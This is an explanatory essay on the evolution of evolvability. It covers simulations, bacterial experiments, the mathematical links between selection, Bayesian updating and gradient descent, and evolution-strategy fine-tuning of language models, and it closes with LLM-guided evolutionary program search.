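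Fitness depends on how well the 50 scored bits match a target string. A perfect match scores 1, and a string with 49 correct bits scores 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. The population is 2,000, and after every 8,000 births the program randomly mutates 10 per cent of the target's bits. Mutation can correct a string's wrong bits only if they are unlocked. Each correction raises fitness by at least 22 per cent, and the open lock spreads with the corrected bit.

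The share of mutable sites rose from 50 per cent to about 60 per cent by the 100,000th birth and about 95 per cent by the five-millionth. It was still about 95 per cent after ten million births. The population also recovered more fitness between changes of target.

This result depends on the settings. If the target changes too seldom, selection favours locking correct bits so that mutation can't change them. If it changes too often, an open lock has no time to prove useful. The locks must also be stable, so Turney made them mutate at a hundredth of the rate of the scored bits.

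Turney suggested that increasing evolvability is a general trend in biological and cultural evolution. His predictions included shrinking species lifetimes and faster recoveries from mass extinctions in the fossil record. His model supports the more modest claim that mutability can spread without a direct benefit when the environment changes at a suitable pace. It also doesn't resolve Sniegowski and Murphy's objection, because Turney allowed crossover only between bit-lock pairs, so a lock always stayed with the bit it controlled. He didn't test whether this mattered.

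Turney's target changes at random, so his population can only become more mutable in general. When a target changes in a pattern, genotypes can evolve to suit that pattern. Nadav Kashtan, Uri Alon and a colleague used *modular goals*, which consist of the same subtasks in different combinations. A circuit might first have to compute (A XOR B) AND (C XOR D), and then (A XOR B) OR (C XOR D). If it has a separate part for each XOR, it needs to change only the part that joins them. Draghi and Wagner report that circuits in several models adapted faster after evolving under modular goals that varied independently.

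Draghi and Wagner tested the objection about recombination directly with their own model, which simulates networks of four genes, each either on or off. Up to 16 connections, with weights between −1 and 1, determine how the genes affect one another and themselves. All four genes start on. At each step, a gene is on if the weights of its connections from active genes add up to more than zero. The pattern the network settles into is its phenotype, and every gene that differs from the current optimum halves its fitness. The optimum changed 64 times, once every 100 generations.

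To measure a network's evolvability, Draghi and Wagner made a population of copies and let it evolve for 25 generations towards each of the 15 other patterns. They recorded the share of mismatches the population eliminated. Evolvability rose over time when the optimum kept changing, but not when it stayed the same.

Evolvability rose in much the same way when the networks reproduced sexually. Draghi and Wagner tested an extreme form of sex, in which an offspring took each connection independently from either parent. When they reduced the benefit of each correct gene from 100 to 10 per cent, so that helpful mutations spread more slowly and recombination had longer to act, asexual populations became more evolvable than sexual ones, but evolvability still rose significantly in both.

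Sex did less damage than Sniegowski and Murphy expected because no single gene made a network evolvable. Suppose a gene is on because its inputs add up to 0.1. A mutation that lowers one weight by 0.15 turns it off. If the inputs add up to 2, a mutation of that size leaves it on. Because the sum depends on several connections, so does the mutation's effect. A helpful mutation can therefore spread only in networks whose other connections suit it, and those same connections made the network evolvable. By contrast, the mutations that a mutator causes work equally well without it.

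The simulation also recorded family trees in its asexual populations. The parents of 628 helpful mutants were more evolvable than the average network of their time, and the mutants were almost exactly as evolvable as their parents. Average evolvability rose while helpful mutations were spreading and fell in between. These results match what second-order selection predicts and make a pure by-product explanation less plausible in this model.

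The most evolvable networks had a moderate surplus of positive over negative weights. Networks with many different phenotypes have weights that sum to a value in this range, so Draghi and Wagner suggest that an evolvable network lies close to the borders between phenotypes. The balance of weights explained about 23 per cent of the differences in evolvability between random networks, while the number of connections, which affects how many mutations a network has, explained only about 1 per cent.

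Although a network of four genes is far simpler than any organism, the model is a counterexample to the claim that recombination generally prevents selection for evolvability. The claim does hold for variants that work separately from the mutations they cause, and the model can't show how much evolvability in real genomes depends on such variants.

### Two kinds of evolvability in Avida

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) studied a much more complicated genotype–phenotype map. They evolved Avida populations of up to 22,500 organisms, each with a genome of 100 instructions, for about 30,000 generations. On average, there was one mutation in every ten births.

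The experiment used two environments, A and B, and six logic tasks. Environment A rewarded three of the tasks by doubling an organism's merit and penalized the other three by multiplying it by 0.8. Environment B did the opposite. An organism that performed exactly A's three tasks therefore had its merit multiplied by 2³ = 8 in A but by 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 in B. After a switch from A to B, it ran at about a sixteenth of its former speed until a mutation changed which tasks it performed.

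Some populations stayed in one environment. Others switched between A and B every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average. In a random regime, the program drew a new combination of rewarded tasks from 64 possibilities about every 30 generations. Each regime had 20 populations.

At the end of the experiment, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common genotype from each population and tested all its single and double mutants, more than three million per genotype. They counted the mutants whose tasks exactly suited the opposite environment.

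| Regime | Median number of mutants suited to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Constant A | 1 |
| Random, every 30 generations | 16 |
| A and B, every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| A and B, every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

The last figure is about 1.5 per cent of all the mutants tested. The populations had moved to a part of genotype space where one or two mutations could often turn an organism suited to A into one suited to B. This effect depended on both the timing and the pattern of change. Random change at the same average pace as the intermediate cycle had no significant effect on this count, because no single alternative came back regularly.

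In populations whose environment had switched between A and B every 30 or 300 generations, two tasks rewarded in the same environment appeared together in mutants more often than expected by chance, and tasks from opposite environments appeared together less often. Kumawat and colleagues found this pattern even after they removed the mutants perfectly suited to the final environment.

The researchers then traced the winning genotypes' ancestors. After a switch, the winning line under the intermediate cycle typically acquired the right tasks within 3 updates of Avida's clock, where a generation takes about 10. Under the slow cycle, it took 19 updates. The ancestors under the intermediate cycle already had many mutants suited to the next environment before the switch. Foresight isn't needed to explain this, because the researchers traced only the ancestors of eventual winners. Lines that were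 poorly placed when the environment changed had lost out, so they don't appear in the record.

Kumawat and colleagues attribute the effect to the borders between phenotypes. In the lineages they traced, a step that increased the number of mutants suited to A tended to reduce the number suited to B by a similar amount, as expected if a lineage keeps crossing the border between the two. Draghi and Wagner's most evolvable networks also seemed to lie near such borders.

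In a second set of experiments, the mutation rate could also evolve, because each offspring inherited its parent's rate with a small random change. The rate started at 0.001 per instruction. The median ended at 9.19 × 10⁻⁴ under the intermediate cycle and at 7.37 × 10⁻⁶ in constant A, about 125 times lower. In the constant environment the rate fell almost without limit, much as in Clune's competitions. Frequent new environments seem to have shortened the wait for helpful mutations enough for higher rates to persist.

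Kumawat and colleagues describe this as the evolution of high mutation rates and suggest that selection came close to optimizing them. "High" can mislead here, because the rate that started at 0.001 barely changed, ending at 0.00092. When the rate started at 0.0001 instead, it nearly doubled under the intermediate cycle, to 1.88 × 10⁻⁴, but fell to 1.61 × 10⁻⁵ in constant A. The cycle therefore favoured higher rates than constancy did, but populations with different starting rates had not converged on a single best rate.

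Organisms under the intermediate cycle kept many mutants suited to the other environment while their mutation rates evolved. The median number was 16,378.5, not significantly different from the median with a fixed rate. The researchers had expected high mutation rates to make such mutants scarcer, because frequent mutations burden a population with harmful changes. In further tests with fixed rates, higher rates did make such mutants scarcer under the slow cycle, perhaps because frequent mutations favour robust genotypes. Under the intermediate cycle, the number rose with the mutation rate up to about 0.0018, then fell.

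Kumawat and colleagues then tested the organisms on 127 unfamiliar tasks, giving them another 30,000 generations to evolve. Organisms that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate did about equally well, whatever regime they came from. Having many mutants suited to A or B didn't help them with the new tasks.

When mutation rates had been free to evolve, descendants of organisms from the intermediate cycle learned a median of 42.3 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 17.9 for organisms from the fast cycle. The researchers then gave the evolved rates to organisms from the fixed-rate experiments, which showed the same differences between regimes. When they gave the ancestral rate to organisms whose rates had evolved, the differences were no longer significant.

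The swap separates two things that are often both called evolvability. An altered mutational neighbourhood helped in familiar environments, and a higher mutation rate helped in new ones. The altered neighbourhood is like a memory of past conditions, so it is useful only if those conditions return. The higher rate produces more mutations of every kind, including more harmful ones.

The study is strong evidence that regularly changing environments can produce both. It doesn't address recombination, because Avida organisms reproduce asexually. The rewards and penalties also prevented the evolution of generalists that do well in both environments, and the organisms couldn't detect the current environment and adjust to it. Kumawat and colleagues say that in the strictest case their results may apply only to single-celled asexual organisms with large populations and high mutation rates, and that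 some genotype–phenotype maps may have no borders that evolution can reach.

### Selection among bacterial lineages

The foresight objection treats selection as a contest between individuals, but whole lines of descent can also survive and replace one another, a process called *lineage selection*. If some lines adapt to each new condition while others die out, the survivors will tend to be more evolvable. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports a three-year experiment that subjected bacteria to this kind of selection.

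The experiment used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can take two forms. One produces cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid it grows in, and the other does neither. A mat creates conditions in which mutants that don't make cellulose do well. These mutants use up the oxygen in the liquid, which then favours mutants that can form a mat at the surface.

Each lineage had to switch back and forth between the two forms by mutation. After six days of growth from a mat-forming cell, the researchers looked for a colony without cellulose and used it to start the next culture. They then allowed three days for a mat-forming mutant to appear. Because each culture started from a single colony, the lineage had to produce the other form anew each time. If a lineage failed, the researchers declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

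They ran four separate groups, called metapopulations, of eight lineages each.

| Metapopulation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A | A general mutator took over, with mutation rates about 300 times as high |
| B | One gene became extremely mutable, while the general mutation rate stayed the same |
| C | A general mutator took over, with mutation rates about 350 times as high |
| D | All lineages died out at the 48th switch |

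In metapopulation B, mutations in many genes could cause a switch, but one regulatory gene gradually became the main target. The important mutations added or removed copies of a seven-letter stretch of DNA, GGTGCCC. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so one extra copy shifts the grouping of every letter after it and disables the gene, and the cell then makes cellulose. Removing the extra copy repairs the gene. Adding two more also repairs it, because the three extra copies total 21 letters, a multiple of three.

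Repeated stretches of DNA also make copying errors more likely, because the two strands can slip and pair up in the wrong place. With six copies of the stretch, slippage mutations in the gene were about 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor. As these mutations became common, extinctions fell from 26 to 10 per cent of lineages per switch. At those rates, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches in a row rises from about 5 to about 35 per cent.

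This gene's history bears directly on premise 2. Before the repeats took over, the gene had collected 24 mutations, each causing a switch that the cells needed at the time. Some disabled the gene or weakened its product, and others restored the function by making cells read the gene more often. By the end of the series, cells read it 30 times as often as the ancestor did, and frequent reading makes copying errors more likely. Every step had an immediate benefit, but different steps left lineages with different prospects. Many other lineages switched just as successfully for a while and then reached genetic dead ends.

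Barnett and colleagues tested the gene further under harsher conditions. They started 32 lineages from one genotype with a single extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every 24 hours. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed at the next one. Lineages that had switched by gaining copies survived, and after ten switches the survivors had eight extra copies on average and up to 16. Losing a copy and gaining some met the immediate requirement equally well, so the lineages' survival depended on whether they could switch again.

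The mutable gene had another, unexpected advantage. During the six-day periods, 21 per cent of the switches caused by repeats came with additional mutations, compared with 6 per cent of other switches. Lineages that switch early have more time for further improvements to spread. At least some of the extra mutations were helpful, and two together raised the fitness of the mat-forming type by about 40 per cent.

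"Memory" would be a more accurate description of this result than "adaptation with foresight", the summary given in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*. The repeats help a lineage switch between two forms that its ancestors had needed many times. They would not have directly helped it produce a third form if the researchers had suddenly demanded one.

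The experimenters also imposed the competition between lineages by deciding what counted as failure and filling every vacancy with a surviving lineage. Without these replacements, all four metapopulations would have died out early. In nature, a different species might take the vacant place, or it might stay empty. A natural population might also keep a few cells of each form, so it wouldn't have to re-evolve the missing one after every change.

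Barnett and colleagues accept that their regime was contrived and that such strict conditions are probably uncommon in nature. They think disease-causing bacteria may come close to meeting them, because these bacteria have to survive repeated attacks by their hosts' immune systems, often after only a few cells have got through. Many of them carry highly mutable stretches of DNA very similar to the one that evolved in metapopulation B. The resemblance makes lineage selection a plausible explanation for those stretches, but the experiment can't show how often lineages of wild bacteria fail and are replaced by more evolvable relatives.

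Lines can also compete on evolvability when nobody replaces the losers. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* describes an analysis of Richard Lenski's long-running *E. coli* experiment, in which strains compete in the same flask. The most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation. This answers part of the worry about Barnett's design, although the bacteria were again living in a laboratory and asexual, so useful mutations stayed with the lines that produced them.

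## Where evolution and learning obey the same mathematics

Repeated DNA gave some of Barnett's bacterial lineages a kind of memory of past conditions. Several researchers have described evolution itself as a form of learning. In some cases, selection and a learning rule follow exactly the same equation. But each equation holds only under certain conditions, which many populations and training methods don't meet.

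### Selection as Bayesian updating

*Bayesian updating* is a rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. The rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of these products over all hypotheses so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Selection among fixed types has the same form. If type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the population and has fitness *wᵢ*, its expected share in the next generation is

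*pᵢ*′ = *pᵢwᵢ*/w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness. The shares take the place of the priors, and fitness takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

Suppose type A makes up 20 per cent of a population and leaves three offspring per individual, while type B makes up 80 per cent and leaves one. The average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so A's share rises to 0.6/1.4, or 43 per cent. Suppose also that a gambler thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and an 80 per cent chance that it lands heads 30 per cent of the time. After one toss that lands heads, the probability of the first hypothesis is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), which is also 43 per cent. The results match because both start at 20 per cent and only the ratio between the offspring numbers, or between the chances of heads, affects the change. That ratio is 3 to 1 in both cases. After three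 generations, or three heads in a row, the odds have gone from 1:4 to 27:4, and both figures are 87 per cent.

The match holds only if offspring are the same type as their parents and the population is large enough for chance to be negligible. Mutation breaks it because mutation can add a type that didn't exist before, whereas a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever happens. If fitness depends on which other types are present, as in the rock-paper-scissors contests of Hash Chemistry, the "evidence" for a type changes as the shares change, and the population may never settle on one type. A type's share is also a count rather than a belief, so A's 43 per cent can't be mistaken in the way that the gambler's 43 per cent judgement about the coin can.

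### The evolution-strategy gradient

Bayesian updating only changes the proportions of existing types, but evolution strategies also have to find new ones. One modern version does this by estimating the slope of the fitness function. It keeps a list of parameters, *μ*, and in each generation makes offspring *μ* + *σv*, where each entry of *v* is drawn from the standard normal distribution, *N*(0,1). It scores the offspring, uses all the scores to update *μ*, and then discards the offspring.

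The method improves the average score of all the offspring that *μ* could have. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, set out the gradient of this average. With one parameter, an offspring at *x* has a probability density proportional to exp(−(*x* − *μ*)²/2*σ*²). The derivative of the density with respect to *μ* is the density itself times (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*², and because *x* = *μ* + *σv*, this factor equals *v*/*σ*. The average score adds up *f*(*x*) times the density over all values of *x*. Only the density depends on *μ*, so

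slope of the average score = average of [*f*(*μ* + *σv*) × *v*]/*σ*

The same argument works for each parameter separately, so the gradient of the expected score is the average of the score times the random perturbation, divided by the perturbation size.

In the earlier example of gradient descent, the weight was 1 and the error was (*w* − 3)², which has a slope of −4 at that weight. Let the score be minus the error, so its slope is 4, and let *σ* be 0.1. If two offspring have draws of 1 and −1, their weights are 1.1 and 0.9 and their scores are −3.61 and −4.41. Multiplying each score by its draw and averaging gives (−3.61 + 4.41)/2 = 0.4, and dividing by 0.1 gives exactly 4, the slope of the score. Less symmetrical draws would give a noisier estimate.

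The derivation does not differentiate the score, so the method also works on scores that have no useful slope. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 as *x* passes 0, its slope at *x* = −1 is zero and gradient descent cannot move. With *σ* = 1, however, 16 per cent of the offspring land beyond the jump, and the offspring's average score has a slope of 0.24.

That is the slope of a smoothed version of the landscape, which can differ from the slope of the original. For a score of *x*³ at *x* = 1, the true slope is 3, but with *σ* = 0.5 the estimate averages 3.75. Sarkar and colleagues found that *σ* has to shrink faster than 1/√*d* for the update to approach the true gradient as the number of parameters *d* grows. The whole perturbation has a length of about *σ*√*d*, so changing each of a billion weights by just 0.001 moves them a total distance of about 32.

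Noise is a further problem. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split each update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. On a landscape with a constant slope, with the scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected movement along the gradient is *α*, the step-size setting. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters or on the number of offspring, *N*. The sideways movement has a typical length of

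*α* × √((*d* − 1)/*N*)

With 30 offspring and 31 parameters, the sideways movement is as long as the useful movement. With 30 offspring and 7 billion parameters, it is about 15,000 times as long, and halving that ratio takes four times as many offspring.

### Small mutations and gradient descent

Trial and error can follow a gradient too, without a formula for estimating it. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) considers a single network whose weights all mutate at once by random amounts of typical size *σ*. The program keeps any mutation that doesn't raise the error. If a mutation raises the error by Δ*E*, it keeps the mutation with probability exp(−*β*Δ*E*), where a larger *β* makes the rule stricter.

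A case with one weight and an error slope of *g* shows where the gradient comes from. Small mutations up and down are equally common. A downhill mutation always survives, while an uphill one of size *ε* survives with a probability of about 1 − *βgε*. Rejecting some uphill mutations makes the weight drift downhill by an average of *βgσ*²/2 per mutation, which matches gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2.

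Whitelam and colleagues proved that, for networks of any design, the weights follow gradient descent plus random noise as mutations become very small, and the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent alone. If *β* is infinite, so that no harmful mutation survives, the rule is the random-mutation hill climber from the Royal Road experiments with real numbers in place of bits. The weights then move downhill by about 0.4*σ* per mutation on average, however steep the slope, which corresponds to a form of gradient descent with steps of fixed length.

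The researchers checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. With 90 parameters, single evolutionary runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. With 7,489 parameters in eight hidden layers, the network they built by averaging 100 runs was essentially the same as the one gradient descent produced.

The proof treats the landscape as a straight slope over the length of a mutation. When mutations are too large for this to hold, averaging more runs no longer brings the result closer to gradient descent. The network may still learn, but along a different path, and with very large mutations it doesn't learn in any practical amount of time. Between these extremes, a large mutation can land on the far side of a valley, which gradient descent can't do.

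The result does not apply to many of the systems in earlier sections. It requires a limit of small mutations, and flipping a bit or replacing an Avida instruction has no smaller version. The proof also does not cover populations that exchange genes or networks whose structure mutates.

### Gene networks that generalise

Models of development also have weights, which describe how strongly one gene affects another. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution can learn, because the same principles govern how selection changes these weights and how learning changes the connections in a neural network.

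The simplest principle is correlation learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the two units it joins are active together. Suppose two genes needed to be in the same state in three of four past environments and in opposite states in the fourth. A mutation that makes one gene push the other towards its own state would have helped in three environments and hurt in one, so selection tends to strengthen the connection. The connection's strength comes to reflect the correlation, although no part of the organism recorded it. *Evolutionary Connectionism* extends the claim to ecosystems, arguing that when selection on the relationships between species happens to stabilize the whole community, the result is equivalent to learning without feedback on overall success.

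If this is more than an analogy, evolving networks should make the same mistakes as learning networks, and the same remedies should work. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested these predictions with a simulated gene network that develops an embryonic pattern into an adult form. The adult forms resemble insects with four features, such as front wings, and each feature has two useful states. The combinations form a class of eight targets if each pattern and its exact opposite count as one. Selection favoured three of the eight in turn. The researchers then kept the evolved connections fixed, started development from random gene activity, and counted the forms that appeared.

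| Generations before the target changed | Forms the network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | The three targets and, less often, three unseen members of the class |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

No rate of switching between targets produced the whole class. At 20,000 generations per target, the match with the three past targets kept improving, but the match with the full class improved at first and then got worse. The network had begun to learn coincidences in its three examples, which machine-learning researchers call *overfitting*. Two unrelated features, each equally likely to be in either state, have a one-in-four chance of matching in all three examples or differing in all three, and nothing in those examples shows that the pattern is a coincidence.

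Kouvaris and colleagues then tried three standard remedies for overfitting. Adding random noise to the targets helped a little, mostly by delaying the problem. A penalty that pushed connections towards zero in proportion to their strength helped about as much, and had an effect like stopping training early. The best remedy was a penalty that pushed all connections towards zero equally, which left the network with fewer of them. Networks that evolved under this penalty produced all eight forms, including one that was missing under the other two remedies. When the penalty was too strong, the network learned nothing.

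In a final test, the researchers fixed the connections and let only the embryonic pattern evolve, for up to 2,500 generations. Networks that had evolved with noise or connection costs reached their targets faster than the others, so generalization improved their ability to adapt. The foresight objection does not apply here, because an organism with fewer costly connections benefits immediately.

These results are good evidence for the predictions, but the task suited the remedy that worked best. The features varied independently, so connections between them were unnecessary, and the researchers set the strength of each pressure according to how well the networks did on the full class of targets. A natural population can't tune these pressures that way. The unseen targets also consisted entirely of familiar parts. When Kumawat and colleagues gave Avida organisms unfamiliar logic tasks, a mutational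 neighbourhood shaped by past environments gave them no advantage.

### Valiant's model of evolvability

Kouvaris and colleagues showed that one kind of network can generalize on one class of targets. Leslie Valiant wanted to know which classes of targets evolution can reach in a reasonable time. In the model he introduced in 2006, an organism is a function that gives a yes-or-no response to every combination of conditions, and one ideal function always gives the best response. Performance is the share of right responses minus the share of wrong ones, so a perfect organism scores 1 and one that does no better than guessing scores 0.

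Each generation tests the possible mutants on a limited random sample of conditions. If any beat the current organism by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that does about equally well replaces it. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if, with high probability, this process can get close to any function in the class from any starting point. The numbers of generations, mutants and sampled conditions must grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem and of the accuracy required.

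Suppose the ideal response is "yes if conditions 1 and 3 both hold", and all combinations of conditions are equally common. An organism that responds only to condition 2 is right half the time, for a performance of 0. A mutant that responds to condition 1 instead is right three quarters of the time, for a performance of 0.5, and a further mutation that adds condition 3 raises it to 1. Rules that require several conditions to hold together are evolvable when all combinations are equally common, because partly correct versions already perform better.

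In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those learnable through *correlational queries*. A learner using these queries can only propose a function and find out approximately how well its answers correlate with the ideal ones, without seeing individual examples. The theorem assumes that the representation and mutations can be chosen freely, so it doesn't show that any real genome has suitable ones.

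Parity functions are learnable but not evolvable. A parity function selects some of its inputs and outputs yes when an odd number of those are on. Suppose there are three inputs and the ideal function selects the first and third. A learner that sees separate examples might find that 100 gives yes, 010 gives no and 001 gives yes, which is enough to identify the function. Random examples also work if their labels contain no errors, because each one gives an equation, and a few more equations than inputs are usually enough.

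An evolving organism's only feedback is its overall performance. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all input combinations, so every wrong one scores 0, even if only one of its inputs is wrong. With 50 inputs, the landscape is Altenberg's needle in the hay, with one correct function among about 10¹⁵ candidates. Other kinds of function don't provide a route to it either, because no function can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with over 100 different parities.

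Gradient descent also has trouble with parity, as the long plateaus in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment with three-bit parities showed. The fast learner has an advantage over evolution here because it has access to individual answers. A neural network that uses those answers only to calculate an average slope loses much of that advantage.

### Evolution strategies for language models

An evolution strategy looks like a poor way to train a language model, because the model has billions of parameters and the noise is thousands of times larger than the signal. Developers usually fine-tune models on reasoning tasks with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers by choosing tokens partly at random, a program scores the answers, and gradient steps make the choices in the better answers more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same question.

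Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, put the randomness into the model's weights instead. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, had each copy answer without random choices, and updated the original by a weighted average of the 30 changes. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for far smaller networks.

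Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy beat GRPO and PPO, another form of reinforcement learning, on all seven models. It raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 21.4 for the better version of GRPO and 17.9 for PPO. In most cases it matched their accuracy with less than a fifth of the training evaluations. When the researchers rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes produced brief strings of nonsense unless they penalized it enough for departing from the original model's behaviour. The evolution strategy produced none, although this comparison had only four runs per setting.

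*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same code for the evolution strategy but did not find this advantage. GRPO was ahead in seven of its eight comparisons. The table gives Countdown accuracy for the two models that appear in both studies, using the better of the two GRPO results from Qiu and colleagues.

| Model | Evolution strategy, original study | GRPO, original study | Evolution strategy, repeat | GRPO, repeat |
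|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Abdi and colleagues describe the two methods as within three or four points of each other, but GRPO led by 22 points on the Llama model. The evolution strategy did about as well on that model as it had in the original study, while GRPO did far better than it had before. Most of the evolution strategy's original advantage may therefore have come from weak results for reinforcement learning, even though Qiu and colleagues had tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, settings or evaluation might explain the change.

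Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) report intermediate results in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. On a model with 4 billion parameters, 300 rounds of the evolution strategy beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points on all four tasks they tried. With 100 rounds, it won on three tasks and lost by nearly seven points on the fourth, chemistry questions. Evolution strategies can evidently compete with reinforcement learning on such tasks, but a large general advantage looks doubtful.

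Researchers partly understand how 30 offspring can be enough. Dailey and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Qiu, found that for much of training all 30 copies did worse than the original, but the original kept improving. If the original scores 60 and two copies score 50 and 54, rescaling turns the copies' scores into −1 and +1, so the update moves away from the worse copy and towards the better one. In a space of billions of dimensions, all random perturbations have nearly the same length, so moving that far from a good position lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences in score depend on the direction of the perturbation.

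The update is also only about an eleventh as long as the perturbations at the settings Dailey and colleagues used, so a loss that grows with the square of the distance shrinks to less than a hundredth. When they made the perturbations smaller, more copies beat the original, but training was slower because random differences in score hid the useful ones. Following only the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the length of a normal update, worked less well than averaging all of them.

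In Rechenberg's analysis, the best share of improvements was about one in five, but here it can be zero. Natural selection has no equivalent, because organisms don't reproduce a weighted average of their failed offspring. A population whose offspring were all worse than their parents would decline. In this form, an evolution strategy is more like measuring a slope than like the survival of better variants.

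Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, later found that training with two copies and right-or-wrong scores can fail because rescaling turns any difference between the two scores, however small, into −1 and +1. Without rescaling, two copies were enough to improve several models on two tasks, though only models that were already fairly capable.

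Sarkar and colleagues made large populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the simplest version draws one random number for each row and one for each column, then multiplies each pair to get a number for every weight. This takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and with large populations it made training about a hundred times as fast. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that on a constant slope this shortcut adds less than 0.1 per cent to the variance of the gradient estimate for a table of that size. It also recovers the exact gradient on quadratic landscapes.

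### Speed, data and the solutions found

Two methods can follow the same equation at very different speeds. In the 90-parameter test of Whitelam and colleagues, ten mutations advanced the network as far as one step of gradient descent. The researchers averaged over 1,000 runs, so the program tested 10,000 mutations for each gradient step. The exact ratio depends on the step sizes they chose, but gradient descent generally needs less computation because it calculates the slope for every weight at once, using the computation of a few evaluations. A method that uses random perturbations has to estimate the slope from many scores. Those evaluations can run in parallel and need less memory, so the two methods may differ less in running time than in the number of evaluations.

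The equations also don't determine how much information a learner gets from its data. Qiu's evolution strategy gave each of 30 copies a single score per round, and used those 30 scores to adjust up to 8 billion weights. A model that learns to predict text by gradient descent gets a separate error signal from every token. Fine-tuning may work with so few scores because earlier training has already brought the model close to many good solutions. Consistent with this, Sarkar and colleagues report that training a language model from scratch needed large populations, the largest of which exceeded a million. But small populations don't always need a pretrained model, since Dailey and colleagues trained a 60,000-parameter image classifier from random weights with only 16 offspring per round.

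Two methods can match on average and still reach different solutions. Whitelam and colleagues compared gradient descent with a network averaged over many runs, but a single run also contains noise. In large language models, the noise dominates. Most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the task, so nothing corrects movement along them and the weights drift at random. Hoy and colleagues calculated that after *T* rounds the total distance should be about *α*√(*Td*/*N*). For 100 rounds with 4 billion parameters, that gives 87, and they measured 87.3. GRPO reached nearly the same accuracy after moving the weights a distance of 1.

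GRPO and the evolution strategy changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the weights practically unchanged, while the evolution strategy left less than 4 per cent so. Even so, networks that blended the two sets of weights in various proportions performed about as well as the originals, so no region of poor performance separates the two solutions.

The extra wandering may harm other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With the evolution strategy, the HellaSwag score kept falling after Countdown accuracy levelled off, and ended about 10 per cent below its best, while with GRPO it stayed steady. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in a row. Its general knowledge score fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 per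 cent with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions, however, rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

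## Language-model systems that rewrite how they improve themselves

In most of the systems described so far, mutations are made without regard to whether they are useful. Avida's copying instruction inserts random instructions, and Qiu's evolution strategy adds random numbers to a model's weights. A language model can instead read a program, look at the tests it failed and suggest a repair. Researchers have built evolutionary searches around this ability since about 2023, and some newer systems can also rewrite the procedure that suggests the repairs. If the rewritten procedure suggests better repairs than the old one, the system has become more evolvable.

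### Informed edits instead of random mutations

Suppose a program of 500 characters fails because one character is wrong. A random substitution must change that character to the right one of 94 other printable characters, which happens about once in 47,000 attempts. A language model given the code and the failed test may well find the error on its first try.

*EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the loop that such systems share. A database holds the candidate programs with their scores and a record of earlier edits. The system selects a parent, prompts the model for an edit, applies it, scores the result and stores it. For crossover, the model combines ideas from two or more parents instead of cutting their code at a random point. Many systems also divide the population into islands that evolve separately, which should slow the kind of takeover that hurt the genetic algorithm on R1.

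Altenberg thought a successful search needs knowledge of the fitness function. In these systems, that knowledge comes from the text and code in the model's training data. It helps most on problems that resemble ones programmers have already written about, and it presumably makes unfamiliar solutions rarer. Each edit also requires a call to a large model, which takes far more computation than flipping a bit.

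Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early system of this kind. It prompted a language model to write short functions based on the better examples so far, and scored each function by running it. Promptbreeder, from the same year, applied the idea to English prompts and also evolved its mutation-prompts, the instructions for changing those prompts. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on longer programs. The model is given earlier programs and their scores and proposes edits, and an automatic evaluator runs the edited program. This approach suits problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical constructions or the speed of a piece of code.

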